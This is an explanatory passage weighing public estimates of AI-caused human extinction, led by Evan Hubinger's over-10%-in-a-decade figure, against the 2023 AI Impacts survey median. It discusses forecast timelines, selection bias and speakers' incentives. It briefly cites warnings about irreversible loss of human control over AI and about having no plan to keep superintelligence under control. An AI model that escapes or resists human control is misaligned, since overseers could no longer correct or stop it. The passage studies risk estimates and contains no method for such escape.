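In September 2026, a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, drew more than 110 million views. Coxon accused leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

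This estimate exceeds the ESPAI median by more than the apparent factor of two, because Hubinger gave a deadline of ten years, while the shortest period in the AI Impacts questions is 100 years. Hubinger also spoke of extinction, while the AI Impacts questions include permanent disempowerment.

With a deadline this short, a person's answer depends heavily on when they expect advanced AI. In the 2023 aggregate forecast, the chance of HLMI by 2036 is about 30%. If extinction could come only after HLMI, then to reach 10%, someone who agreed with that forecast would have to believe that HLMI arriving by 2036 had about a one-in-three chance of killing everyone by then. Someone 80% sure that HLMI will arrive by 2036 would need only a one-in-eight chance. An answer of "over 10% within a decade" may therefore reflect an expectation that HLMI will arrive soon as much as a belief that it is dangerous.

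Other well-known estimates refer to different outcomes again:

| Person | Estimate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate | 10% to 20% | AI causes human extinction |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | At least 10% | AI leads to human extinction |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" |
| Roman Yampolskiy, computer scientist | 99% | AI causes an existential catastrophe |
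| Yann LeCun, AI researcher | Effectively zero | AI causes an existential catastrophe |

Axios gives the estimates by Hinton and Amodei, and Field gives those by Yampolskiy and LeCun. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Nanda called a risk of that size "ridiculously high". Some warnings contain no number. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that month, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

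Such statements cannot replace a survey, however many are collected, because these people were not chosen at random. They became known for their views, or chose to speak, or a journalist chose to quote them. Of the 1,321 researchers who answered the general extinction question in 2023, about 620 gave at least 10% and about 700 gave less, so a reporter could quote many people from just one group and make researchers appear to agree. Safety researchers are especially unrepresentative, since many chose the job because they considered the danger serious.

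People who speak publicly also have reasons to slant their answers that anonymous respondents don't. Axios reports that many people saw Hubinger's post, a few weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public, as either a public relations blunder or marketing through fear. These reactions don't show that the estimate was insincere.

The 5% median can't show that Hubinger's 10% estimate is wrong. It comes from an October 2023 survey that gave equal weight to alignment specialists and to people who had hardly thought about the subject before opening the questionnaire. It also doesn't include reasons. Hubinger said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control, a claim about the inside of a company that a survey of conference authors could not have supplied. Outsiders can question the company about that claim and judge it separately from the 10%.

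To learn whether Hubinger's view is common at Anthropic, someone would have to ask all of its researchers the same question, with the same deadline, in an anonymous survey and record how many did not answer.
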